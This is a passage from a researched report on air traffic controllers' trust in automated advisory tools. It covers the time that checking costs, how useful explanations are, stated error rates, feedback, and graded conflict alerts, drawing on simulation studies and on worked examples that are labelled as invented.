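To tell whether people keep checking a tool out of habit or because they still expect errors, an experimenter would have to improve the tool until checking was no longer worthwhile. Suppose participants lose 100 points for accepting wrong advice and 2 points for each check, so that checking is worthwhile if the tool is wrong more than 1 time in 50. The tool is wrong 1 time in 10 at first. The experimenter then repairs it so that it is wrong 1 time in 1,000, tells the participants, and asks how often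 they expect it to be wrong. Participants who keep checking are acting out of habit if they answer 1 in 1,000, but are reasoning correctly from an outdated estimate if they answer 1 in 20.

After a tool is repaired, controllers' estimates of its reliability are quite likely to be outdated. In Guo and Yang's model of trust, old failures still count after a repair. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* also reports that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids. Telling controllers how reliable the repaired tool is could correct a wrong estimate, but it might do little to change a habit of checking.

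Procter and Rouncefield note that British controllers learn routine checking in training, and the rule also supports this practice. Only the checking time that an error adds can be attributed to the error, since routine checks are already part of running a sector. Like the Berlin students who had been told to cross-check, controllers may have little room to check more.

### What checking costs a sector

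Suppose a controller receives 40 advisories an hour and, because of past errors, spends an extra 15 seconds checking each one. The extra checking takes 10 minutes of every hour. Whether it slows traffic depends on how much spare time she has.

In the invented sector below, each aircraft takes one minute of the controller's time and comes with one advisory. The sector is full when the controller is busy for 45 minutes of the hour.

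| Aircraft due per hour | Minutes of work without extra checking | Minutes of work with extra checking | Aircraft handled with extra checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 37.5 | 30 |
| 36 | 36 | 45 | 36 |
| 40 | 40 | 50 | 36 |
| 45 | 45 | 56 | 36 |

Up to 36 aircraft an hour, the controller has enough spare time to do all the extra checking. Beyond that, every additional aircraft has to wait or go another way, because the checking cuts the sector's maximum by a fifth, from 45 aircraft an hour to 36. This would slow traffic only in the busiest sectors at the busiest times, so an average over the whole day could easily hide it. The checking would also have no effect on traffic whenever something other than the controller's time was the limit, such as a runway or a thunderstorm.

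Fifteen extra seconds per advisory is probably an overestimate. If a routine check takes 15 seconds and an error lengthens it by about 6%, the increase in the Berlin students' checking of diagnoses, the extra time is less than a second per advisory, or 35 seconds an hour. If an error lengthens it by a third, the increase in Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the extra time is about three minutes an hour. A controller who adds 15 seconds only for climbing aircraft, and gets 8 advisories about them in an hour, spends two extra minutes. These are rough estimates because students clicking on a spacecraft display may not resemble controllers examining a radar screen, but they suggest that the extra checking takes much less than ten minutes an hour.

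Checking also saves some time. If the tool is right 95% of the time, about 2 of the 40 advisories are wrong. If the controller would need two minutes to sort out the traffic after accepting each wrong advisory, catching both saves four minutes. The 15-second checks then take a net six minutes an hour.

The largest uncertainty is whether controllers would keep up the extra checking when they are busy. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that experts as well as novices monitor automation too little when other tasks compete for their attention. People may also check more when checking doesn't delay them. In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues discuss, the most automated aid acted on its own diagnosis unless the user vetoed it within a fixed time. Its users could not finish sooner by agreeing quickly, and they checked for longer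 than users of a less automated aid. When Manzey and colleagues let students confirm a diagnosis at any time, those with the most automated aid confirmed fastest.

If controllers behave in the same way, they will check when they have time to spare and check less when traffic builds up. Past errors would then reduce throughput little or not at all, and the risk would be that wrong advice gets through in the busiest periods. Nobody has tested this directly. Manzey and colleagues compared trust and checking between students who had and had not seen an early error, but they did not compare the two groups on the side tasks, where lost time would have been most likely to show.

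### When controllers find the conflicts themselves

A controller who strongly distrusts a conflict probe may stop using it and search for conflicts on her own. This could slow traffic more than checking individual warnings does. A 2015 NASA simulation gives some idea of the effect. Eight retired American controllers, with an average of 25 years' experience, each worked a high-altitude sector with up to 18 aircraft, about the traffic level at the time, or up to 22.

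In some runs, the controllers searched for conflicts themselves and pressed a key when they found one. In others, software searched, and the radar screen showed no traffic until the software found a conflict. The researchers measured how long the controllers then took to issue a clearance that solved the conflict. *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task* (Mercer, Gomez and colleagues) covers all the runs, which lasted 20 or 60 minutes. *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?* (Mercer, Gabets and colleagues) covers only the 60-minute runs.

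| Measure | Controller finds conflicts | Software finds conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Solved within 30 seconds, all runs | 59% | 49% |
| Solved within 30 seconds, 60-minute runs | 53% | 51% |
| Average time to solve, 60-minute runs | 68.1 seconds | 44.9 seconds |
| Workload from 1 to 6, lighter traffic, 60-minute runs | 2.48 | 1.69 |
| Workload from 1 to 6, heavier traffic, 60-minute runs | 3.12 | 2.11 |

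Across all the runs, controllers more often solved a conflict quickly when they had found it themselves, probably because they already understood the traffic around it. This advantage almost disappeared in the longer runs. The average time was 23 seconds shorter with the software, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.088), but the difference in workload was significant at both traffic levels. Mercer and colleagues suggest that fatigue slowed the controllers who had to search for an hour.

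The times are hard to compare. When controllers found a conflict themselves, timing started when they pressed the key, which may have been some time after they noticed it. When the software found one, timing started at once, but the controller faced overlapping labels that she had not been able to tidy. Both problems make the software look slower than it was. However, controllers who found their own conflicts sometimes delayed a clearance on purpose to fit it into a larger plan, which raised their average time but doesn't mean they were slow to find a solution.

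Controllers who relied on the software tended to solve each conflict as it appeared, and some said the blank screen was cumbersome. Mercer and colleagues think this may have led to cruder solutions, such as simple altitude changes. The controllers answered questions about the traffic as accurately as when they searched for conflicts themselves, but took about a second longer.

The difference in workload probably overstates how much a controller would lose by abandoning a real probe, because the screen was blank between conflicts, leaving the controller nothing to watch. Controllers don't work that way, and the researchers never intended it as a way of running a sector. A probe would probably reduce workload less for a controller who kept watching the traffic while it searched.

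The simulation also did not test what happens after an error. The researchers did not set out to make the software fail, and they fixed the amount of traffic in advance, so controllers could not have handled more or fewer aircraft in either condition. Homola's *Analysis of Human and Automated Separation Assurance at Varying Traffic Levels* compared solving conflicts by hand, with the help of software and by software alone, at one, two and three times the then-current traffic. The automation brought significant safety benefits, but Homola also fixed the traffic levels in advance.

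No field study has linked a tool's past errors to lower throughput. Such a study would have to look at sectors already full, because elsewhere the controllers' spare time could hide the effect. It would also have to separate extra checking from other effects of an error, such as controllers abandoning the tool or managers limiting traffic until engineers fixed it.

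## Do explanations help controllers judge advice?

Checking a tool's advice takes controllers time, and they can still miss errors. An explanation, such as a display or short text showing what the software took into account, might make checking quicker and more thorough. It might instead only make controllers more willing to accept the advice, or teach them how the software works. Researchers often treat these as a single aim, although an explanation can achieve one and harm another. Most experiments with controllers have measured acceptance and understanding, and few have measured whether explanations helped controllers tell good advice from bad.

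### Acceptance, understanding and judgement

In this invented example, a tool gives 1,000 resolution advisories, 50 of them wrong, and a controller works with three versions of its display.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 760 of 950 | 20 of 50 | 780 |
| With a persuasive explanation | 855 of 950 | 30 of 50 | 885 |
| With an explanation that helps her check | 855 of 950 | 10 of 50 | 865 |

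A researcher who recorded only how often controllers accepted advice would choose the persuasive explanation, although controllers let through three times as many errors with it as with the explanation that helps them check the advice.

A controller who understands how the software works may still misjudge its advice. For example, they may know that it looks for the shortest safe path but not notice that it has left out a third aircraft. Knowing the algorithm isn't always necessary either, since a controller may see at once that a proposed turn leads into other traffic.

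### Five kinds of explanation

Suppose the software proposes turning the second of the two crossing airliners behind the first. It could show which aircraft it took into account by drawing coloured circles around those that limit what the second airliner can do. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) uses such circles for Project Bluebird's agents. If a third aircraft is close to the new path and has no circle, the software has probably missed it.

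It could also draw its whole plan on the radar screen, showing where the airliner will turn, where it will rejoin its route and how closely it will pass other aircraft. The controller could then follow the line and look for traffic in the way.

A heat map shows the alternatives that the software tried. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, describes one that is green where the software found safe paths for an aircraft and red where the paths it tried came too close to other traffic. A controller who would rather turn the airliner left can see whether that side is green. She can also see how long she can wait, because the green area ends where a turn would come too late.

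A map of safe headings and speeds is the fuller diagram that Westin's trainees preferred, a ring around the aircraft with its lowest speed at the inner edge and its highest at the outer edge. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, explain how software fills it in. Each nearby aircraft blocks a triangle of headings and speeds that would bring the two closer than 5 miles. If the aircraft are *d* miles apart, the triangle's angle is

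2 × arcsin(5 ÷ *d*)

At the start of the example, when the two crossing airliners are 116 miles apart, the triangle's angle is about 5 degrees. At 27 miles, when the conflict alert could first go off, it is about 21 degrees. The controller solves the conflict by choosing any heading and speed outside the triangles. The map shows the traffic, not the software's reasoning, so it would look the same whatever the software recommended.

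The software could also display explanations in words. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for the control tower at Alicante, Spain, that suggests the order in which aircraft should use the runway. Beside each aircraft's place in the queue, it can display "Expected time to use the runway" and a time.

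None of these displays tells the controller how often the software is right, which is a different kind of information.

### Twenty-one participants, three displays

The European research project ARTIMATION compared explanations for the genetic-algorithm adviser described earlier. Hurter and colleagues tested 11 experts and 10 students in Toulouse. Seven of the experts were instructors, and the other four were former controllers working in research or training. The students were about to leave for their first control centres.

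Each trial began with a 45-second video of traffic containing a conflict. The participants then studied the software's solution for up to a minute, though they could move on after 30 seconds. Finally, they drew the solution they would use themselves and answered questions. They did this with three displays:

- The "black box" showed only the solution, with the new paths, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
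- The heat map added the green and red areas.
- The storyboard showed the solution as a series of pictures. It could add a less efficient alternative and a "limit" solution, which showed what the controller would have to do if she delayed.

| Measure | Solution only | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' understanding of how the software produced the solution (1 to 5) | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
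| Students' understanding (1 to 5) | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Experts who preferred it | 11 of 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Students who preferred it | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The participants understood the plain solution significantly better than the storyboard, and found it more acceptable than either of the other displays. Their trust did not differ between displays. The extra information also did not improve their own sense of understanding. When the researchers asked after each conflict whether participants understood why the software had produced its solution, the average score for hard conflicts was 3.44 with all three displays.

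In interviews, experts said the plain solution was familiar and easy to understand, and let them decide faster. They complained that the heat map covered other information on the radar screen, and thought the storyboard took so long to read that a controller might lose sight of the rest of the sector. Some students liked the heat map because it let them find their own path, for instance around bad weather. Participants generally wanted to call up the explanations when they needed them.

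Hurter and colleagues conclude that explanations are not always necessary. They advise against showing them when a controller has to decide very quickly, because she will take time to compare the software's solution with her own. They see more use for explanations in training, in developing the software and in reviewing events afterwards.

This is a reasonable conclusion about what controllers will accept, but the experiment did not test whether they could spot bad advice. Most participants thought the software's solutions were good, so there was little for an explanation to expose. Even the "black box" displayed the whole plan and the passing distance, which turned orange below 7 miles, so a controller could check the most important facts about the solution from that display alone. The results suggest that heat maps and storyboards added little to a clear plan, but they do not show how controllers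 would manage with only an instruction, such as a new heading.

### The same people, a different conclusion

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, analysed the same 21 people again, comparing only the heat map and the plain solution. They estimated workload from brain activity recorded by a headset each participant had worn, using the ratio between one kind of brain wave at the front of the head and another further back. Workload was lower with the heat map (p = 0.034), for both experts and students.

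The reduction in effort was small, and it may have occurred because the heat map made the solution easier to assess or because participants assessed it less carefully. Only a record of their mistakes could distinguish these possibilities, and Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on speed, accuracy or errors. Their suggestion that such displays could lead to fewer errors and quicker decisions is therefore a hypothesis.

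The second analysis also contradicts the first on acceptance. Both measured it by combining participants' answers to the same two questions: whether they would want to use the tool in future and whether they liked its interface. In the earlier paper, the plain solution scored significantly higher than the heat map, but Cartocci and colleagues report the reverse.

One of the papers may have the direction of the difference wrong, because the test Cartocci and colleagues used shows only that two averages differ, not which is higher. The interviews support the earlier version, since all 11 experts and 6 of the 10 students preferred the plain solution. The project has published its data, so other researchers could settle the question.

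### When do controllers want an explanation?

The ARTIMATION team designed its displays and then asked controllers for their opinions. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, started by asking whether controllers wanted explanations at all. They interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries, with an average of 7.8 years' experience, in video calls lasting at least two hours.

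The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI system had found a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. For each of 11 reasons for wanting an explanation, the researchers then asked whether the controllers would accept the advice and whether they needed it explained.

| Situation | Controllers who needed an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report on the decision | 8 of 8 |
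| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 of 8 |
| Learning from the software's solutions | 6 of 8 |
| Getting different advice for two similar conflicts | 6 of 8 |
| Disagreeing with the advice | 4 of 8 |
| Doubting a new system because of inexperience with it | 1 of 8, and 2 only on demand |
| Agreeing with the advice | 0 of 8, and 1 only on demand |

Controllers most wanted explanations for work done after the conflict, but they considered that work less important. When they ranked the 11 goals, those involving reports and supervisors tended to come near the bottom and safety near the top, though the differences were not statistically significant. Two of the six controllers who wanted to learn from the software or understand its inconsistencies said these explanations would matter more after the shift than during it.

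Five of the eight controllers found explanations unnecessary when a controller doubts a new tool. One said that a person who already distrusts the software will also be sceptical of its explanations. If that is typical, an explanation can do little to restore trust after an error until the tool has given some correct advice.

All eight controllers said they would accept advice that matched their own assessment, and almost none wanted it explained. Skipping the explanation saves time, but a controller and the software may have made the same mistake, as can happen with software that imitates her. She may then agree with a dangerous turn and see no reason to look further.

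These answers came from interviews about an imaginary tool, so they show what controllers expect to want, which may not be what helps them. Fennedy and colleagues call their study preliminary. Its most useful suggestions are controllers' requests for a "Why?" button that highlights the relevant aircraft or brings up a short text, and for a way to turn explanations off. Controllers said keywords would be enough.

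### Can people find faulty advice?

Borst and colleagues tested this directly at Delft with 16 students and staff, none of them professional controllers, who knew the map of safe headings and speeds from earlier experiments. They supervised software that occasionally proposed a new heading or speed for an aircraft and carried it out after 30 seconds unless they rejected it.

In half of the test scenarios, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 miles behind its position on the radar screen. The software drew the map from the broadcast position, so it put the triangle for that aircraft in the wrong place. The map then showed a gap that looked safe but would lead to a loss of separation. Three of the four recommendations in each of these scenarios were wrong.

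Participants could discover the error because each triangle should point towards the aircraft that causes it. The 7.5-mile error can turn the triangle by up to 30 degrees if that aircraft is 15 miles away, but by at most about 11 degrees if it is 40 miles away. Borst and colleagues say that nobody would notice the error by eye beyond 50 miles.

All 16 participants had the map. For half of them, clicking on a triangle also highlighted the aircraft responsible, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its triangle. In the more complicated traffic, significantly more participants with this feature than without it identified the faulty aircraft and explained what was wrong with it. In the simpler traffic, the feature made no significant difference.

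However, they did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice. Both groups accepted much of it, and one person in each group accepted all of it. This was partly because the experiment let participants steer an aircraft by hand only after the software had proposed something for it. Ten of the 16 pressed a button, usually "accept", just to get control, and then did what they wanted. Others thought the broadcast position was off to one side and judged the advice only inefficient, so they accepted it and adjusted the turn afterwards. This is further evidence that acceptance is a poor measure of what people believe about advice.

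In the simpler traffic with a faulty aircraft, participants who had the extra feature also took longer to respond and opened more maps. Borst and colleagues suspect that the feature helped them see more ways to solve each conflict, which made them more inclined to override the single solution the system advised. A controller who sees all the safe options can more easily reject dangerous advice, but she may also reject good advice because she prefers another solution.

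Everyone had the map, so the experiment tested only the highlighting. One significant improvement in diagnosis is fairly weak evidence, given 16 people and many measures. But two of the three people who rejected nearly all the wrong advice had the highlighting and mostly started from the triangles, which the designers thought was the most efficient approach.

### More detail, the same errors

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports a larger experiment that separated the two kinds of mistake. In each of 120 missions, 193 novices chose between two uninhabited vehicles with advice from software. The task did not involve air traffic. The software was 65% reliable for some participants and 90% reliable for others throughout the session.

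All participants saw a graph of each vehicle's scores for travel time, fuel and how easily others could detect it. Half also saw how the software had calculated them, including which hazards along the route it had counted and how much each had raised or lowered the scores. The software's errors were leaving out a hazard or miscalculating its effect, so people with the extra detail could find an error by comparing the graph with the hazards on a map.

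When the advice was right, participants given more detail both accepted it and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate 94% of the time, compared with 88% for the others. Their correct decisions took an average of 13.5 seconds, compared with 18.0, and they reported a lower workload. Participants whose software was 65% reliable did worse with right advice than those whose software was 90% reliable, but only when they were given less detail.

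But the detail did not help them reject wrong advice. When the software was 90% reliable, people rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations with the extra detail and 67% without it. With the extra detail, they rejected more (76%) when the software was only 65% reliable. The researchers think people examined the explanation less closely when the software was usually right, but they did not record where anyone looked. The participants may instead have looked at the missing hazard without noticing it, as Manzey and colleagues' students did with spacecraft readings.

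The improvement from 88% to 94% when the advice was right may also come partly from the scoring. Participants who accepted a sound recommendation but misjudged the information behind it got no credit, so some of the gain could reflect people understanding the software better rather than rejecting good advice less often.

If this pattern applies to controllers, explanations would mainly reduce the under-trust that follows an error and do little about over-trust. They would help a controller who has started to reject good advice but would not protect one who accepts whatever a highly reliable tool proposes, and tools in live use have to be highly reliable.

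### Watching Project Bluebird's agents

Project Bluebird's trials came closer to controllers' own work. Controllers watched two agents control a simulated sector and commented aloud. One agent, Hawk, follows rules, while the other, Falcon, uses optimisation. For each new aircraft, Falcon looks for the most efficient plan, identifies the other aircraft that plan affects and the ones those affect in turn, then optimises all their plans together.

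Both displays marked the aircraft that the agent treated as relevant and listed the agent's recent clearances. Falcon's display also showed its plans as magenta lines. Hawk doesn't plan beyond its next clearance, so the controllers had to infer from the list what it was trying to do.

The displays helped controllers find mistakes. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots. At that rate, an aircraft 10 miles behind would take 25 minutes to reach the 5-mile separation minimum. The controllers concluded that Hawk was too cautious about aircraft flying one behind the other. In another case, they could not understand why Hawk kept steering an aircraft that could have gone back to its own route.

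Falcon, the more sophisticated agent, needed a more elaborate explanation than Hawk. Its complete plans gave controllers more information but were harder to interpret. One controller said that Hawk immediately showed which aircraft mattered, while Falcon also showed its plans for all the others, which was a lot to take in.

The controllers' opinion of an agent worsened as it repeated a failure. One described a growing "amount of negativity" after an agent again failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft. Well-calibrated trust should fall in this way if the agent really has that weakness. The displays may have sped up this loss of trust, because they let controllers recognise two failures as the same kind. However, the researchers did not compare the controllers' opinions with a count of each agent's errors, so the controllers could have become too distrustful.

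The controllers also judged the agents by the standards of good controlling. An agent could keep every aircraft safely apart and still lose their trust by giving unnecessary instructions. The displays therefore revealed some differences in style, as in Westin's experiments, and explanations that make such differences easier to see may make controllers less likely to accept safe advice.

Procter and colleagues call these findings preliminary and do not say how many controllers took part. Nobody watched the agents without the displays, so it is unknown how many mistakes the controllers would have found anyway. The controllers were also only watching, and someone responsible for the sector would have much less time to discuss why an agent had circled a particular aircraft.

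### Reading time

The most common objection to explanations is that busy controllers don't have time to read them. In ARTIMATION, participants spent at least 30 seconds with each solution, at least twice as long as the 15-second check in the earlier example of a full sector. At that rate, 40 advisories an hour would take a controller at least 20 minutes.

The Alicante assistant deals with this by offering explanations at four levels of detail. Venditti and colleagues set a limit on how long each should take to absorb:

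| Level | What the controller sees | Time to absorb it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An overview of expected arrivals and departures | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | Each aircraft's place in the queue and the main reason for a change | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | The data and steps behind the change | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | A log of all changes in the session, for review afterwards | 1 to 5 minutes |

Controllers see the second level by moving the cursor over an aircraft and the third by clicking. When the software moves a new aircraft to the front of the queue, a label beside the one it replaced shows "New #1" and the new aircraft's callsign. After early sessions with controllers, the designers removed levels that nobody needed. The times are targets, not measurements, because the designers had tested only simple prototypes when they published the design.

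Calling up explanations only when needed would reduce reading time considerably. If a quarter of 40 hourly advisories surprised the controller and she read ten seconds of text about each, she would spend less than two minutes an hour reading. But she would read nothing about advice that matched her own plan, even when that plan was wrong.

An explanation can also save time if it replaces a slower check. The novices choosing vehicles decided 4.5 seconds faster with more detail, perhaps because it appeared as symbols on a graph instead of text. But they had no other task, and at Delft, where participants had traffic to watch, extra help with the map slowed some responses.

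### Convincing reasons for bad advice

Explanations might also make wrong advice more convincing. When people got no feedback, Jones and colleagues' always-wrong chatbot persuaded them at least as well as the always-right one. Text is probably the riskiest form of explanation, because a false sentence can sound as sensible as a true one. Some students in ARTIMATION began to doubt their own solutions when the software's differed. Such doubt is useful if the software is right, but it could lead them to abandon a correct solution if the software is wrong.

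Explanations vary in how easily a controller can test them. "This turn is safest" gives her nothing to check, but if the software circles the relevant aircraft, she can compare the circles with the radar screen in a second or two. If a relevant aircraft has no circle, she has reason to doubt the advice, however confident the software seems. Controllers found Hawk's mistakes this way, and the vertical display in Trapsilawati and colleagues' experiments similarly helped people recover when an adviser failed for the first time.

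A testable explanation helps controllers find errors only if they have a reason to look for them. The novices with the detailed graph could have found the software's mistakes by looking for a missing hazard symbol, but they still accepted about a third of its wrong recommendations.

### Explanations that don't match the calculation

An explanation may also misrepresent how the software reached its advice. ARTIMATION's heat map is fairly faithful, because the researchers drew it from paths that the algorithm had tried. But the algorithm also scores solutions on their length and the number of instructions, and the colours show neither. Experts said they were unsure why the algorithm made its choices. A path that the algorithm never tried would also have no colour, and a controller might wrongly think that the path was unsafe.

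At Alicante, rules written by engineers produce the text, while an optimiser produces the queue using landing times predicted by a machine-learning model. "Expected time to use the runway" is the optimiser's result, not its reason. If the model has misjudged a landing, the text will repeat the mistake in clear, concise wording. A controller can still catch it because she has her own estimate of when the aircraft will land.

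The problem is harder when the advice comes from a learned model. Methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each input contributed to the model's output. ARTIMATION tried these and a third method on predictions of take-off delays, using red bars for factors that increased the delay and green bars for those that reduced it. Fennedy and colleagues report that controllers criticised all three because the factors had little bearing on their work. Such explanations are also approximations, and even if they are good on average, they may be poor in the unusual situations where the model goes wrong.

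One reply is that a controller can decide whether to accept a turn by knowing where it leads, without knowing how the software chose it. A map of safe headings and speeds can show her this without describing the software, so it can't misrepresent the calculation. But at Delft, the same wrong position had distorted both the advice and the map, and the map made the dangerous gap look safe. Participants could discover this only by comparing the map with the radar. A display for checking advice should therefore use different data from the advice wherever possible, or at least let the controller compare the two sources.

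Faithful explanations matter more when controllers are learning where a tool is weak. If the software gives a plausible but false reason for an error, such as the wind when the real cause was a clearance nobody had typed in, controllers will be careful in the wrong situations. Faithfulness also matters in reports, where all eight controllers in Fennedy and colleagues' study wanted explanations. Two of them liked the idea that the software could write a report "in a way that protects me". An explanation written to protect a controller might not help an investigator find out why the advice was wrong.

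## Do reliability information, better alerts and training bring trust to the right level?

An explanation can show a controller where a proposed turn leads, but not how often the software's turns are wrong. An air traffic service could tell controllers that error rate, make doubtful alerts interrupt them less, or train them on the tool's failures. These measures are meant to lower trust where controllers trust a tool too much, as well as raise it where they trust it too little. Most experiments on them tested only whether trust, speed or accuracy increased, and few involved controllers.

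### Stating an error rate

The simplest measure is to tell people how often a tool errs. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) tested this outside air traffic control, with 70 novices from a Canadian university who looked for mines in sonar images of the seabed. They viewed two blocks of 100 images, half of which contained a mine, and software drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. The software was right on 83 images in each block, but the researchers changed the kind of error it made.

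| Setting | Mines found | Mines missed | False alarms | Boxes that were right | Unboxed images that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low false-alarm rate | 39 | 11 | 6 | 87% | 80% |
| High false-alarm rate | 45 | 5 | 12 | 79% | 88% |

Before each block, the researchers told half of the participants which setting the software was on and gave them a false-alarm rate. The others heard only that the software was imperfect and its number of false alarms could change. The informed group trusted the software more and kept a steady standard for reporting a mine, whereas the uninformed group reported mines more readily in the block where the software did. A steady standard was better because mines were equally common in both blocks.

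But the informed group was no better at telling mines from other objects. Across both groups, participants were right on 81% of images with the low setting and 82% with the high one, compared with 84% when they worked alone after some practice. The software, which was right 83% of the time, therefore gave them no advantage, whether or not they knew its error rate.

The rise in trust is also poor evidence of calibration, because the researchers gave people misleading figures. Their script said to expect false alarms on 24% or 12% of trials, but those were the rates for images without a mine. The rates across all images were 12% and 6%. People who were told double the true rate still trusted the software more than people who were given no rate. They may have been responding to the openness, or to learning how the software worked, rather than to the number.

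A single trust rating also can't capture how trust should have changed with the setting. With the high setting, a box deserved less trust and the absence of a box deserved more. In Meyer's terms for alerts, people should have complied with the boxes a little less and relied on their absence a little more.

Telling controllers the false-alarm rate would mislead them even more, because real conflicts are rare. In the earlier invented example of a conflict alert set to a low threshold, the software flagged 2% of harmless pairs, yet 91% of its alerts were false. A controller who heard "2% false alarms" might expect nearly every alert to be true. The share of alerts that are true would be far more useful, and Knocton and colleagues recommend studying it. That figure would have to be specific to the kind of traffic.

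Telling controllers a tool's true reliability may also put some of them off using it. Controllers in EUROCONTROL's trials who demanded at least 99.95% reliability might refuse a tool labelled 95% reliable, even if they worked better with it.

### A confidence figure for each output

Software could instead show how likely each alert or advisory is to be right. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe a "likelihood alert", which sounds only when the chance of a real loss of separation passes a threshold. The software might project a loss of separation in 75 seconds but give no alert because only 5% of similar situations had ended in one. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025), in *Signal Design Handbook*, also suggest telling controllers how likely an alert is to be true.

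Such a figure could help a busy controller decide which advisories to check. Suppose she receives the 1,000 advisories from the earlier example, 50 of them wrong, but has time to check only 200, and that checking a wrong advisory always reveals the error.

| What the display shows | Which advisories she checks | Wrong advisories caught |
|---|---|---|
| 99% for level traffic, 79% for climbing traffic (accurate) | The 200 for climbing traffic | 42 |
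| 95% for everything (accurate only on average) | 200 at random | 10 |
| 90% for level traffic, 99% for climbing traffic (inaccurate) | 200 of the 800 for level traffic | 2 |

An inaccurate reliability figure is worse than none because it draws the controller's attention away from the errors. The middle row shows that being accurate on average isn't enough. A useful figure has to differ between good and doubtful advice, and it has to match how often the advice is right, so that about 79% of the advisories labelled 79% are correct.

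Engineers can test this by comparing past likelihood figures with what happened, but the outcomes of conflict alerts are hard to interpret because controllers intervene. In the sectors and hours that the FAA team sampled in 2007, no alert ended in a recorded loss of separation. A program that learned only from those outcomes would give every alert a likelihood of zero. That figure would estimate the chance of a loss when controllers do their job, but a controller needs to know the chance if she does nothing. Allendoerfer and colleagues point out that determining whether an instruction had been necessary would require an extensive review of the aircraft's paths and flight plans.

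An accurate reliability figure can also go out of date. If half the alerts in one sector are true, and engineers move the software to a sector where real conflicts are half as common, only about a third of the alerts there will be true. Unless someone checks the figure against outcomes again, the display will still show 50%.

Experiments that Allendoerfer and colleagues cite found that graded and likelihood alerts reduced the harm from false alerts, especially under high workload. But in Wickens and Colcombe's study of student pilots, a middle alert level for doubtful cases did not prevent a small cry-wolf effect.

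### Feedback after each decision

People could also learn how reliable a tool is by being told after each decision whether they were right. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested this with 80 students in Tel Aviv, again outside air traffic control. The students played quality inspectors, judging from the length of bars in a picture whether a product was faulty. They judged 60 pictures alone and then 200 with an automated aid. For half of the students the aid was right 90% of the time, which was better than they could do themselves, and for the other half it was right 70% of the time, which was worse. Half of each group were told after each answer whether they were right.

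Wiczorek and Meyer reported a statistical measure of how well the students told faulty products from sound ones. The table shows this measure converted into the share of correct answers expected from someone who favours neither answer.

| Who decides | Good aid | Poor aid |
|---|---|---|
| The aid alone | 90% | 70% |
| Students alone | 81% | 81% |
| Students with the aid, no feedback | 84% | 79% |
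| Students with the aid and feedback | 89% | 79% |

Without feedback, students using the good aid did not do significantly better than students working alone. With feedback, they followed the aid more and did nearly as well as the aid itself. Feedback did not help students with the poor aid, who did slightly worse than if they had ignored the aid.

This seems to conflict with the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which feedback taught people to stop following an adviser that was always wrong. People soon notice when an adviser is always wrong, but to reject an aid that is right 70% of the time, a student has to notice that it is less accurate than she is, which means keeping track of both its accuracy and her own.

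Wiczorek and Meyer suggest another explanation, that people treat an aid as a teammate and feel they should make some use of its help but also contribute something themselves. They would then follow a poor aid too much and a good one too little. Wiczorek and Meyer doubt that overconfidence was the main cause, because students who had been more confident in their own judgement did not use the aid less, contrary to what Lee's work on trust and self-confidence would predict.

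The results show no increase in trust from feedback, although the abstract reports one. Students with the good aid rated their trust at 3.4 out of 5 with feedback and 3.3 without it. Feedback improved how people used the aid without changing how much they said they trusted it, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the improvement.

During a shift, a controller cannot get this kind of feedback on advice that she rejects, but a service could replay the rejected advisories in a simulator afterwards and show her how many would have worked. The replay would have to use the recorded winds and the paths that the other aircraft flew, because using the forecast that misled the software would make its mistakes look correct.

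### Grading alerts and letting them return

Giving controllers feedback and error rates does not change the tool. Alert designers try to make the tool more trustworthy, or at least make it interrupt less when it has little useful information. Allendoerfer and colleagues, who had estimated that over four-fifths of American conflict alerts were unnecessary, proposed an alert with three levels of urgency.

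| Level | Time until loss of separation | What the controller sees and hears | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Long | "CA" flashes slowly in red above the callsign, without a sound | Watch the pair, and preferably tell the pilots about each other |
| Alert | Short | The aircraft's whole label turns red and flashes slowly, with a slow, low tone | Warn the pilots, and preferably change a course or height |
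| Alarm | Almost none | The label flashes fast, with a fast, high tone | Change a course or height at once |

Most situations would stop at the quiet first level. Controllers would seldom hear the alarm, so they would have less reason to ignore it or turn it down. The main difficulty is deciding where to set the boundaries between levels. The last level has to start early enough for a controller to understand the problem and a pilot to respond, which takes at least 20 seconds according to the finding IFATCA cites.

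Controllers can already silence an alert, but they may worry that it will stay silent if the danger grows, and that others will then blame them. Allendoerfer and colleagues therefore proposed a snooze button. A silenced alert would come back if, for example, the conflict still existed 20 seconds later, or if the predicted loss of separation was 45 seconds away instead of 75. Controllers could not silence an alert that was already that urgent when it first appeared.

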